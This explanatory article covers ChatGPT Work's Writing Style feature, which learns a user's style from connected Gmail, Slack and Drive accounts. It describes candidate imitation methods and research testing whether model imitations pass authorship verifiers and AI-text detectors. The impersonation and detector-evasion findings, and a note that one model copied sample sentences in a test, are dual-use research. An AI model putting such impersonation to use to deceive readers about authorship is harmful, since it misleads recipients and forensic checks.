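# ChatGPT Work's Writing Style feature: how it learns and reproduces a user's way of writing

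## What did OpenAI add to ChatGPT Work in September 2026?

OpenAI announced Writing Style on the social network X on 7 September 2026. It is a feature of ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer office tasks for a user. The user gives ChatGPT access to an account, such as Gmail, and it learns how they write from the emails, chat messages and documents it finds there, then drafts new text in the same style. Before this, users who wanted ChatGPT to sound like them mostly had to describe their style or paste in samples of their writing.

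The announcement was short, and OpenAI has published very little about the feature since. The other public sources are press reports from the days around the announcement, most of which seem to be based on a single article, and OpenAI's general documentation for ChatGPT Work.

### ChatGPT Work and connected apps

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. Ordinary ChatGPT, called Chat in the app, replies to a message with a message. Work is an agent, a program that takes a goal and carries out a series of steps on its own, using other software as needed. If a user wants a budget summary, Work can look up the figures in a spreadsheet, read the email thread in which colleagues argued about them, and produce a finished document. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users can follow Work's progress, change its direction and approve important actions as it goes. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT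 Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* (Revell, 2026) reported that Work ran on the model GPT-5.6 at launch and came with plugins for Slack (a workplace chat service), Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint (Microsoft's document store for organisations).

Chat and Work overlap a good deal, and both can use plugins. OpenAI advises new users to use Chat for questions, brainstorming and quick edits, and Work for tasks that have several steps and end in something they will review. Work may take longer and use more of a subscriber's credits. Chat is enough for a one-line reply to a colleague, but Work is better suited to a reply that depends on last month's correspondence, a file in Google Drive and a Slack message. Users usually send the text Work produces under their own names, which is probably why a style feature made sense there.

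Work can only do such things through connected apps, which are outside services that a user has authorised ChatGPT to read from or act in. To connect Gmail, the user finds it in ChatGPT's list of plugins and installs it. Chico State's *Connect Microsoft 365 Apps (Outlook, Teams, SharePoint) to ChatGPT*, a guide from a Californian university, describes a possible next step, in which the user signs in to the outside service and approves access through OAuth. OAuth is a standard method for letting one service into an account on another without sharing the password. After approval, ChatGPT can reach only the data the user could already see.

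According to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, a Gmail connection lets Work find emails, pull out details and draft replies, and a Slack connection lets it find conversations, summarise them and draft messages. In Notion, a service for notes and shared pages, Work can look things up and create or update pages.

None of this access was new in September 2026. *ChatGPT Business Features Now Include Gmail/Outlook Connectors* (Crouse, 2025) described an earlier version more than a year before, when OpenAI called them "connectors" and the list already included Google Drive and SharePoint. Writing Style added a new use for the material, which is to learn how the user writes. For example, if a user emailed a client to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, Work could already use that email to get the date right. Writing Style can also use it as evidence that the user opens with "Hi both", writes in short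 paragraphs and signs with an initial.

### From a leaked template tool to the announcement

OpenAI had experimented with something similar in the spring. Android Authority's *ChatGPT's writing may soon start sounding more like you* (4 March 2026) describes screenshots of unreleased parts of ChatGPT's web version, which the AI engineer Tibor Blaho posted on X. One showed a window titled "Create a template (Beta)" for writing blocks, the panels in which ChatGPT presents a draft for editing. The window was meant to let users upload examples so that ChatGPT could match their tone, structure and voice. Android Authority warned that the tool might never appear in that form.

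OpenAI has not publicly linked the template tool to Writing Style, so it is a guess that one developed from the other. Writing Style starts from the user's accounts, whereas the user would have picked each text for a template. They could have made one template from their sales emails and another from their articles. The description did not require the uploads to be the user's own writing, so they could also have used a colleague's reports.

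Writing Style first became public on 4 September, when the X user Gael Breton posted a screenshot and asked, "Is this new in ChatGPT?" The technology site Stuff reproduced the post. On the setup screen, ChatGPT offered to "write in your voice by referencing examples from your connected apps", and asked to connect to the user's messaging, documents and email. Stuff, relying on Digital Trends, reported that the feature was still in testing and that only some people could see it.

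The most widely circulated report came from BleepingComputer, a computer security news site. OffSeq's *ChatGPT can now connect to your personal apps to mimic writing style* (2026), a repost, dates it to 10:36 UTC on 7 September. That was 3:36 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so the company's own announcement most likely came later that day. BleepingComputer wrote only that OpenAI "appears to be testing" the feature. *ChatGPT will be able to mimic the user's style through connected applications*, from the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua, also relayed that a limited number of testers had access.

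Several outlets were still reporting the feature as a test. *ChatGPT peut désormais imiter votre style d’écriture* (Ogouchi, 2026) described it that way on 8 September. Two days later, *ChatGPT quiere leer tu Gmail para copiar cómo escribes* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) called it a closed test with no date for general release, and added that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI had confirmed its existence. OpenAI's dated announcement is stronger evidence than these accounts, which look like late retellings of the BleepingComputer story. Both may also be partly right, because OpenAI often releases features in stages, and a subscriber who looked on 10 September may well not have found the feature.

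### What the feature promises, and from which apps

OpenAI said in its announcement that ChatGPT would pick up, for example, a user's favourite phrases, sign-off and capitalisation habits. Suppose a consultant writes to clients in lower case, says "quick one" before every request and ends with "cheers, J". A draft from Work would ordinarily have a full greeting, standard capitals and "Best regards" at the end, but with Writing Style on it should use lower case, "quick one" and "cheers, J".

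A user can check these surface habits at a glance. Other parts of a person's style are harder to spot, such as how bluntly they refuse a request, how much they explain, or what they leave out when writing to somebody they know well. The announcement's examples don't show whether Writing Style captures any of that. OpenAI has not published test results for the feature, including how often a draft passes as the user's own or how many writing samples ChatGPT needs to get close.

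Sources disagree about which services ChatGPT can learn from. OpenAI's announcement named Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and SharePoint, but the early reports list Notion and not SharePoint. The early reports probably share a source, so they should count as one observation of a test version. OffSeq's repost and Ogouchi's article list the same four services in the same order (Slack, Google Drive, Notion, Gmail), and dev.ua, which credits BleepingComputer, begins its list in that order too.

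The announcement is the better guide to the released feature, but Notion may still work. ChatGPT Work can connect to both Notion and SharePoint, and either list may have included only examples. OpenAI may equally have replaced Notion with SharePoint between the test and the release. A Notion user would have to open the setup screen to find out.

The feature divides its sources into messaging, documents and email, and most people write differently in each. Linguists call a variety of language suited to one audience or medium a register. A system that learned from a user's Slack messages and then wrote a board report in the same register would be worse than one that didn't imitate the user. TIC's en la Web reported, without giving a source, that ChatGPT would distinguish how a user writes in Slack from how they write in Gmail. The three categories would make that distinction easy to build,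 but they could also just be a convenient way to organize a list of apps on a screen.

### Setup and availability

Users on a paid plan set up Writing Style in ChatGPT on the web, and Work then applies it on the web and on mobile. They also have to connect a suitable app if they haven't already, because otherwise ChatGPT has no writing samples to draw on. In a workplace, connecting an app can depend on someone else, because OpenAI treats access to a plugin, access to the app behind it and authorisation of the user's account as separate controls. An employee might therefore have Work but be unable to connect the company's email.

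"Paid plan" may not include Go, OpenAI's cheap subscription. OpenAI left out Go and the free plan when it launched Work on the web and mobile. Go subscribers who cannot open Work on the web presumably cannot set up Writing Style there. The feature would then be available on Plus, the next plan up, as well as on Pro and the plans for businesses and universities. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can switch Work off for some or all members.

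Reports differ on whether free users of the desktop app get anything, and inconsistencies in OpenAI's own pages help explain why. On 16 July OpenAI announced a new desktop layout in which users choose between Chat and Work, and described the update as live for all plans. A free user could reasonably take that to include Work. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Work and Codex* says more narrowly that Work is available on the desktop when a user's plan and workspace include it. Even a free user who can open Work on the desktop cannot use Writing Style, which requires a paid plan.

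OpenAI named the web and mobile as the places where Work applies a learned style. Work runs on OpenAI's servers in both, and those conversations also appear in the desktop app, where the user can continue them. It is unclear whether Work would use a paying subscriber's style for a task that starts on the desktop and runs on the user's own computer.

OpenAI has also not explained whether Writing Style learns from all of a user's connected accounts, or whether the user can restrict it to one. Since 28 August, subscribers on most paid plans have been able to connect several Gmail accounts to ChatGPT at once, and on 17 September OpenAI extended this to other plugins and to all plans. Many of those users will have a personal account and a work account, and write quite differently in each.

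The model that writes the drafts has probably also changed. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Work on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and it listed writing among Terra's supported tasks. Users can pick a model or leave the choice to a default setting. A draft from November may therefore come from a different model than one from the week of the announcement, even if both are based on the same writing samples, so impressions from September are a poor guide to how the feature performs now.

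### How little OpenAI has documented

OpenAI normally lists a new ChatGPT feature in the release notes and, if it needs explaining, publishes a help centre article about it. It seems to have done neither for Writing Style. The consumer release notes, as they stood on 30 October, go from the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a new image generator on 8 September, with nothing for the 7th and no entry for Writing Style on any other date. The feature's size doesn't explain the omission, because the notes include details as small as a game of Snake that some users can play while they wait for the image generator to produce a picture.

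Business customers have no further information about Writing Style. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* have no entry for it between 9 September and 26 October, although they list dozens of other changes from that period, many involving connected apps. The help article on Work does not mention the feature either, although OpenAI revised that article after the announcement (it covers GPT-6.1 Sol, which arrived three weeks later).

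OpenAI's list of help centre articles, *ChatGPT*, had no page devoted to Writing Style in mid-November. It had pages on custom instructions, ChatGPT's "personality", and adjusting its warmth and use of emoji, all of which affect how ChatGPT writes. A more general article could still mention the feature, but a user who wants to correct a style that ChatGPT has learned wrongly, or make it forget one, has no obvious page to open. The general rules for connected apps partly explain what ChatGPT may read and keep.

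There was no sign by early December 2026 that OpenAI had withdrawn or substantially changed Writing Style. OpenAI publishes notices when it retires products and features, as it did in the second half of 2026 for its Atlas browser, group chats and custom GPTs. The lack of a notice for Writing Style is only weak evidence that it is still running, because OpenAI did not list its launch in the consumer release notes.

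## How can a language model pick up one person's writing style?

A large language model can write in many styles because its training text came from many people, but it lacks information about the individual user. A system can include that information in the input each time the model drafts something, or it can change the model itself. OpenAI has not published which method Writing Style uses, but research on similar systems shows what each method needs and where it tends to go wrong.

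### What style consists of

Style is roughly whatever stays the same in a person's writing when the subject changes. A program can measure much of it, such as average sentence length, commas per hundred words, how often messages open with a greeting, and which greeting they use. TechRadar's *ChatGPT can write like you*, a guide for ordinary users, suggests looking for similar features by eye, including short or winding sentences, swearing and emoji.

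Function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "upon", are a less obvious part of a person's style. They hold a sentence together and have little to do with its subject. Everyone uses them constantly, but in slightly different proportions, and hardly anyone chooses them deliberately. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used them to work out who wrote the disputed essays in the *Federalist Papers*, a 1780s series supporting the US constitution. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while James Madison almost never used it. In office email, a person might similarly write "but" where a colleague would write "however", or drop "that" from "I think that we should".

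The order of a message is part of style too. Some people open with their request and then explain it, while others give two paragraphs of background first. To measure this, a program has to label what each sentence does (greeting, request, reason, apology) and record where each label tends to appear. Language models are good at this labelling, so the measurement is much easier now than it was for earlier statisticians.

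Some of these habits are explicit. A consultant who signs off with "cheers, J" knows about the habit and could state it as a rule, and it is visible in a single email. A one-line instruction is enough to copy it. Other habits are implicit, such as preferring "but" or giving reasons before refusing. They appear only as tendencies across many messages, and the writer often can't report them. No comparable instruction can reproduce how often the writer uses "but", because a short email may have only one place for it.

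Frequency matters for surface habits as well. Suppose the consultant says "quick one" before one request in five. A system that records the habit but not its frequency will put the phrase in every email, and the drafts will read like a parody. A good imitation has to get the rate about right over many drafts, which is hard to judge from any one of them.

### From a mailbox to a draft

People can do a small version of this process by hand. In the University of Maryland's *Email Style Exercise*, participants give ChatGPT 10 to 20 emails they have sent, ask it for a style guide, and save the result as standing instructions for later chats. An automatic system can read far more messages, but it needs to do some cleaning that a person does without thinking when picking out 15 good emails.

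The sent folder is the natural place to start, but other people wrote much of the text in it. If the consultant writes 30 words above a client's 400-word email, 93% of the words in the sent message are the client's. A system has to remove quoted replies, forwarded messages, and boilerplate such as legal disclaimers and "Sent from my iPhone". A simple way to find boilerplate is to look for text that repeats word for word across messages. But a sign-off like "cheers, J" also repeats, so the system needs a way to keep it while deleting the job title and phone number underneath.

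It is harder to tell who wrote what in a shared document. A report in Google Drive may have four authors and an editor who made their styles more alike. The revision history shows who typed each passage, but it credits pasted text to whoever pasted it. When the author of a passage is in doubt, it is better for a system to leave the passage out, since losing one sample matters little if there are hundreds of others. Ideally, it should also leave out ChatGPT's own earlier drafts, which Stuff expects to accumulate in users' accounts.

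Next, the system sorts the remaining messages by register and, if possible, by recipient. It then summarises each group into a style profile, keeps the messages and looks up suitable ones when needed, or does both.

When the user asks for a draft, the system assembles the model's input. This might contain the task ("tell Priya the report will be two days late"), the facts from last week's correspondence, the profile for client emails, three old emails to clients, and an instruction to copy their style but not their content. The model then writes the draft one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text so far. If all three emails end "cheers, J", that ending becomes much more probable than "Best regards". The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change.

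Finally, the user edits the draft and sends it, and the system can compare the two versions. If the consultant has deleted "I hope you're well" from five drafts in a row, the system should add an instruction to the profile to leave it out. Changing Thursday to Friday only corrects a fact, so the system should learn nothing about style from that edit. Many edits change both style and facts, and the system has to guess which changes are which. In the University of Maryland exercise, the user handles this step by telling ChatGPT what sounds wrong, and the exercise recommends two or three rounds of correction. OpenAI has not said whether Writing Style learns from edits.

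### Why a system should sort messages by register

An invented example shows what happens when a system ignores register. Suppose it has collected 200 sentences by one user:

| Register | Sentences | Average length (words) | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack messages | 120 | 6 | 720 |
| Emails | 60 | 14 | 840 |
| Documents | 20 | 24 | 480 |
| All together | 200 | 10.2 | 2,040 |

The pooled average of 10.2 words per sentence doesn't match this person's Slack messages, emails or reports. At that length, Slack sentences would be 70% longer than the user's own, email sentences would be noticeably shorter, and report sentences would be less than half their usual length.

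The pooled average also depends on how much the user writes in each place. If they send another 300 Slack sentences, still averaging 6 words, the pooled average drops to about 7.7. A system that relied on it would start writing shorter sentences in reports, even though the user hasn't changed how they write anywhere.

The solution is to keep separate averages for Slack, email and documents, and use the one that matches the draft. The target is then 6 words for Slack, 14 for email and 24 for a document. Greetings, punctuation and everything else in the profile should be separated in the same way. So should the examples in a system that shows the model old messages instead of calculating averages. If it picked sentences at random from this user's collection, 60% of them would come from Slack, whatever the draft was for.

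Sorting sentences into groups leaves fewer in each. Twenty document sentences may all come from one report, and that report may have been unusual. Writing Style's three categories still would not separate an email to a close colleague from one to a client's lawyer, but splitting the 60 email sentences by recipient might leave only five for the lawyer.

Statisticians estimate the average of a small group by mixing in the average of the larger group it belongs to. Suppose those five sentences to the lawyer average 20 words, and the user's emails in general average 14 words per sentence. If the system gives the general average the same weight as 15 sentences, its estimate for the lawyer is (5 × 20 + 15 × 14) / 20, or 15.5 words. As the user writes more to the lawyer, those emails count for more and the estimate moves towards 20. Whether OpenAI does anything like this is unknown.

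### Showing the model a profile or old messages

In-context imitation means showing a model writing samples or a description of a style without changing the model's weights. A style profile is the form that uses the fewest resources. A page of notes takes up a few kilobytes and adds little to the input, and the user can read it and fix mistakes. In the Maryland exercise, ChatGPT writes the profile in several lengths, including a long version for a project's instructions and a paragraph to paste in front of a single request.

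A profile is limited because a person or a model has to put the style into words. A description like "friendly but direct" fits millions of people. "Opens with 'Hi both', gives the decision in the first sentence, apologises at most once" is much more useful, but even a careful description leaves out most of the writer's implicit habits. The main reason to show the model real messages is that they contain all of those habits.

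An archive with thousands of messages is too long to include every time, so the system has to choose. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and write it as

$$\hat{y} = M(x,\ R(x, P_u, k))$$

where $x$ is the task, $P_u$ is the user's collection of past texts, $R$ is a search program that picks the $k$ most relevant ones, $M$ is the model and $\hat{y}$ is the draft.

Most search programs judge relevance by topic, so they can retrieve examples in the wrong style. For the email that tells Priya about the late report, a topic search might find a stern complaint the consultant once sent to a supplier whose report was late, which matches the subject but not the tone. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this mismatch as one reason retrieval dilutes a user's style. In mid-2026, *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*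 (2026) still listed it as the main limitation of retrieval.

A system can reduce the problem by filtering for register and recipient before topic, for example by considering only emails to clients. Another option, from *SteerX* (2025), is to write a style description first and then select the past texts that best fit it. This needs only an ordinary model and a search index.

### Training the model on one person's emails

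Fine-tuning changes the weights. Training on $n$ of the user's texts looks for the weights $\theta_u$ that make those texts most probable:

$$\theta_u^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(M(x_i;\theta),\ y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ is what the user wrote in response, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model assigns a low probability to the words the user chose. After training, the system can work without samples of the user's writing in the input because the model's weights encode the user's habits.

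The best-documented example for email is Panza (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024), a writing assistant designed to run entirely on the user's own hardware. It is old for this field and used small models such as Llama-3-8B, but its design still shows clearly what fine-tuning on a mailbox involves.

Panza trains a language model on pairs of instructions and emails, but a mailbox contains only the emails. People don't write "email Joanne to set up a meeting on Wednesday" before they email Joanne. Panza therefore has a language model read each sent email and write an instruction that could have produced it, with just enough detail for an assistant to reconstruct the message. This is a version of an existing technique called Reverse Instructions. Training on these pairs teaches the model to turn a short, plain instruction into an email as the user would write it.

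Ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights also takes more than 60 GB of graphics card memory, far more than a home computer has. Nicolicioiu and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. This took less than 24 GB, which a strong gaming computer has, and further compression reduced it to less than 15 GB. Training usually took less than an hour, and a MacBook Pro with 18 GB of memory could then write an average email in about six seconds.

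Panza also retrieves old emails when it drafts. When the researchers added retrieval to a model they had already fine-tuned, its drafts unexpectedly matched the content of the user's real emails less well. They suspected that the model was copying too much from the old messages. They then included retrieved emails during training too, leaving them out some of the time, so that the model learned to ignore the irrelevant ones.

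To find out how much data the method needs, they trained models for seven people on 25 to 150 emails each. They scored the drafts with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a draft shares with the person's actual email. With 25 emails the models reached 90% of their score with the full training set, and with 75 to 100 they roughly matched it. A second measure, MAUVE, compares a whole set of drafts with a set of real emails and is closer to a measure of style. It took more emails to level off. This may be because implicit habits take more examples to learn than surface ones, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

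### Steering the model with a style vector

A newer method adjusts the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its weights. Each layer of the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. Zhang and colleagues found that they could represent a person's style as a direction in the space of these vectors, and shift the activations in that direction as the model writes.

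They begin with a set of requests and the user's real responses. For each request, an ordinary model (they used GPT-3.5 Turbo) writes a neutral response. They then run both responses through the model they want to steer, record the activations at the last token of each, and subtract the neutral ones from the user's. The style vector is the average difference:

$$s_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{user}} - a_i^{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

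Both responses answer the same request, so most of the content should cancel out in the subtraction and leave the style. While the model drafts something new, the system adds the vector to the activations $h$ at every token it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha s_u$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative value pushed drafts away from the user's style, and a very large one disrupted the text altogether. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the method worked best from about the 15th layer onwards.

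The subtraction doesn't remove content completely. If a colleague proposes a meeting and the user declines but the neutral response accepts, the difference between the two replies includes the refusal as well as the style. Such differences should partly average out over hundreds of messages, but a person who refuses most meetings may end up with a vector that makes drafts more negative.

*SteerX* tries to deal with this by cleaning up the history first. It separates the parts that reflect the user's preferences from the parts anyone might have written, and condenses the former into a short style description $S$. It then runs the model with and without the description and takes the difference between the two sets of scores for the next token:

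$$F(x) = \text{logits}(x, S) - \text{logits}(x, \varnothing)$$

Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose "Cheers" scores 1.0 without the description and 3.5 with it. The description adds 2.5 to the score, and the system can strengthen or weaken that effect. *SteerX* is therefore partly a profile method and partly a steering method, and the user could in principle still read the description.

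### Data, cost and privacy

Zhang and colleagues measured the resources that three of these methods use with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The ranges below span the averages for four writing tasks.

| | Retrieved examples | Fine-tuning | Style vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation per user | 0.4–1.2 s | 62–132 s | 12–27 s |
| Time per draft | 8–19 s | 19–26 s | 10–16 s |
| Storage per user | 0.10–0.83 MB | 17 MB | 0.01 MB |

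The absolute times are out of date, but the differences between the methods are informative. Retrieval needs almost no preparation but slows down as the archive grows. Fine-tuning is slow to prepare, and it is also slow to use because the system has to load each user's adapter and merge it into the model. A style vector is about 1/1,700 the size of an adapter.

Adapters for a million users would need 17 terabytes of storage, compared with 10 gigabytes for style vectors. This difference is probably a weaker objection to fine-tuning than it looks, because 17 terabytes is not much for a large AI company. The company's own models would need larger adapters, but training and loading them would still cost more than storing them. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* nevertheless gives both training and storage as reasons why fine-tuning is hard to offer to many people.

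In Zhang and colleagues' tests, retrieval did better than fine-tuning on tasks where users had a short history, and worse where they had a long one. The researchers left out the email tasks because they had no access to the private data, so their results come from texts such as reviews, headlines and tweets, which are less messy than an email archive.

The main privacy question is where the user's messages go and what remains afterwards. Retrieval repeatedly puts original messages into the model's input, including any information about other people. With a profile, the system needs the originals only to create or update it, and the profile can leave out names and subjects. Fine-tuning may cause a model to memorise passages, so deleting an email from the archive can leave traces of it in the adapter. A style vector is hard to turn back into text, but the system must still process the user's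 messages to calculate it.

Panza runs entirely on the user's computer, so it doesn't send the archive to a company, but the user can only use models that fit on that computer. Writing Style can't work this way on the web or on mobile, where ChatGPT Work runs on OpenAI's servers.

### Which method OpenAI's wording suggests

The setup screen's phrase "referencing examples from your connected apps" most naturally describes in-context imitation, where ChatGPT reads the user's texts, or its notes on them, without any change to the model. OpenAI would be less likely to use this phrase if it trained a separate adapter for each subscriber. But this is interface text for ordinary users, and OpenAI may not have chosen the verb for technical precision. The announcement used the word "learn", which would fit any of the methods.

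Two facts about ChatGPT Work are better reasons than the wording to expect in-context imitation. First, OpenAI added four models to it between 22 September and 26 October. An adapter or a style vector generally works only with the model it was made for, so OpenAI would have had to make new ones for every user each time, whereas a profile or a set of old emails works with any model. Second, ChatGPT Work could already search Gmail and Slack for facts, so searching them for writing samples would take little extra work.

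It is harder to tell whether Writing Style stores a profile, retrieves old messages for each draft, or does both. The habits OpenAI mentioned, such as sign-offs and capitalisation, would be easy to record in a profile. Patna Press describes a system that identifies word choice, tone, sentence structure and punctuation from the samples, which also suggests a profile, but the outlet does not attribute that description to OpenAI. A combination seems most likely, since including a profile every time takes little compute and a few real messages supply what it leaves out.

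ChatGPT Work shows its progress during a task, so users may be able to find some evidence of how it imitates their style. If someone asks for a two-line thank-you note that needs no facts from the mailbox, and Work searches their sent mail anyway, it is probably retrieving writing samples. If it doesn't search, it is more likely to be using a profile or samples it saved earlier.

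## How closely can models imitate an ordinary person's writing?

Models imitate a person's style measurably better when given samples of that person's writing. In most published tests, their drafts still don't pass for the person's own, and models from late 2025 and 2026 are not clearly better than those from 2024. Email is one of the easier genres to imitate, although the best-known email result is weaker than it looks. None of these tests used Writing Style itself, so they only show what similar methods achieve.

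### How researchers score an imitation

Authorship verification tests whether the same person wrote two texts. Authorship attribution picks the most likely author from a list of candidates. With 150 candidates, a random guess is right less than 1% of the time, so researchers often count an attempt as correct if the true author is among the top five guesses.

Many verifiers rely on a style embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that a trained model computes from a text. Training pulls texts by one author together and pushes texts by different authors apart, whatever their subjects. Several recent studies use a model called LUAR, which learned from Reddit posts. To compare two texts with embeddings $u$ and $v$, researchers usually calculate the cosine distance:

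$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. Some studies instead report cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the distance, so a higher score means a closer match.

AI-text detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram estimate whether a machine wrote a text. A draft could pass one and still read like the work of someone other than the user.

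People can also judge the imitation. Strangers can compare a draft with a real sample, colleagues can draw on years of messages, and the user can say whether they would send it. Human judging is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) shows how that can go wrong. For each of 50 bloggers, a judge model read ten posts and wrote five yes-or-no questions about the blogger's style. Drafts that another model wrote from a style profile matched 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts matched only 43%.

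A test that rates the copy above the original isn't measuring resemblance. According to Sawant, this happened because language models had produced the profile and the questions in much the same way, so the drafts contained the very features the judge checked for. Across 1,000 drafts, the judge's scores had almost no correlation with LUAR's (r = 0.013).

### From a similarity score to a verdict

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) used Amazon reviews to set a threshold for judging from LUAR distance whether two texts are by the same person. They measured the distance within 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person and 2,144 pairs by different people. It averaged 0.197 for the same person and 0.371 for different people, and a threshold of about 0.265 separated the two groups best. The groups overlap, so any threshold will misclassify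 some pairs.

Suppose a verifier with that threshold compares four drafts with the consultant's old emails. The numbers here are invented:

| Draft | Distance | Verdict | What the consultant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a call to Friday | 0.19 | Same author | Sends it |
| Answering a client's complaint | 0.21 | Same author | Rejects it |
| Confirming an invoice | 0.27 | Different author | Sends it |
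| Declining a proposal | 0.38 | Different author | Rewrites it |

The invoice email misses the threshold by only 0.005 and the refusal misses it by much more, but both fail. With a threshold of 0.30, the invoice email would pass, but so would more texts by strangers.

The reply to the complaint scores well because its punctuation, function words and phrases match the consultant's usual emails. But it opens with "quick one" and makes a joke, which the consultant would never do with an angry client. The verifier has no information about the client's mood or whether the consultant meant to offer a refund. A low distance means the consultant could plausibly have written these sentences on some occasion, so the consultant still has to decide whether they suit this complaint.

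Authors also accept text that a verifier would reject. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants wrote some alone. For others, they supplied the facts and edited a generic draft from OpenAI's o4-mini until it sounded like them.

Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but by LUAR's measure they were still closer to AI text than to what the same person wrote alone. Participants nevertheless rated the edited drafts and their unaided writing as equally representative of their style, and their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (r = 0.244). Baumler and colleagues leave open whether participants missed traces of the model's style or saw them and didn't care. People may also feel that a draft is more their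 own after just spending several minutes on it.

### Everyday authors in four genres

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with ordinary writers. It used texts by 400 people: 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users, 50 Reuters journalists and 150 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal emails became public. Six models each produced more than 40,000 texts: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

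For every test, GPT-4.1 first summarised a real text by the author. The model being tested then received the summary and five other texts by the same person, chosen at random, and had to write the piece in that person's style. The researchers compared the result with the real text. As a baseline, they had four of the models write from the summary alone. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Genre | Verified as same author: no samples → five samples | True author in top five: no samples → five samples | GPTZero says human, five samples |
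|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93% → 95% | 84% → 87% | 0.1% |
| Email | 85% → 96% | 29% → 60% | 17% |
| Reddit | 57% → 64% | 19% → 27% | 0.7% |
| Blogs | 8% → 19% | 17% → 39% | 0.5% |

In email, 96% of the drafts passed verification, but this overstates how well GPT-4o imitated people, because 85% passed even when it had seen none of the person's writing. Those drafts probably passed because they retold the same message as the real emails, in the same format.

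Attribution, which tests whether a text can be matched to its author, is more informative here. The right person was among the top five candidates for 29% of emails drafted by a model without writing samples, 60% of those drafted with five samples, and 80% of real emails. The samples therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) makes the related criticism that the good email scores came from a custom-built verifier. When tested with established forensic methods, GPT-4o could not consistently pass as the target author, even when the prompt contained genuine samples of that author's writing.

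The news scores also depend heavily on content. Each journalist covers a particular beat, so a summary alone often reveals who wrote the article. The models did much worse on blogs and Reddit posts, which are informal and vary more.

Detection rates depended heavily on the model. GPTZero classified 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's email drafts as human, compared with 17% of GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is better at recognising text from OpenAI's models. If so, the difference may have nothing to do with style.

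In a smaller test with 30 email writers, using samples on the same topic as the new message reduced top-five attribution from 69% to 36%. Samples from one narrow topic probably show less of a person's range, which is another reason for a system not to search the mailbox by topic alone. Matching the samples to the new message's length made little difference to attribution in email. Giving the model the opening of the real message, up to 50 words, raised the share of messages that GPTZero classified as human from 37% to 47%, but lowered attribution.

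The study had no human judges and covered only English. The samples always came from the same genre as the draft, so the study didn't test how well a model would write a report after learning from Slack messages.

### Do newer models do better?

These models are old, and five samples aren't many. Gupta and Ishihara addressed the models' age by testing six newer ones, including GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They made the task easier by choosing the 100 Amazon reviewers whose writing varied least from one review to the next. Each model saw three reviews of about 700 words and had to review a different kind of product in the same style.

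None of the drafts by GPT 5.2 or GPT 5.2 Pro came under the 0.265 threshold, compared with 2.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But Gemini had copied sentences from the samples. With a short prompt, its drafts contained 743 exact sentence matches with the samples, while the reviewers' own reviews had 58 with one another. A longer prompt that forbade copying only reduced Gemini's matches to 690.

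Copying is cheating in a test of style, but it is less clearly wrong in office email, where people do reuse whole sentences. Most of the other models reused the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did themselves. Copying becomes a problem when the sentence contains a fact. "Happy to extend the deadline by a week" may be just how the consultant writes, but it was an answer to one client and may not apply to another.

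The average distance between GPT 5.2's drafts and the reviews they imitated was 0.449, greater than the 0.371 between two random reviewers. Sawant found the same pattern with a small open model, Qwen 3 32B. Its imitations had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.51 to the target bloggers, while the average similarity was 0.63 between different bloggers and 0.76 between posts by the same blogger. Qwen's imitations did vary with the target, enough that LUAR could usually identify which ones were meant for the same blogger, but the model's own habits were much stronger.

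Some of those habits may be trivial. Gupta and Ishihara also trained a classifier to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart, and it was right 87% of the time. The features that helped it most include "I've", "it's" and "don't", each of which is listed twice, probably because some texts had straight apostrophes and others had curly ones. If so, a find-and-replace would remove part of the difference, and the same inconsistency may have increased the LUAR distances, though it is unlikely to account for all of them.

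Five of the six models found it easier to imitate reviewers who wrote more consistently. The correlation between consistency and ease of imitation was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.39 for GPT 5.2. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. The effect of consistency is another reason to sort a mailbox by register, because someone who seems inconsistent across a whole mailbox may be quite consistent in their emails to clients.

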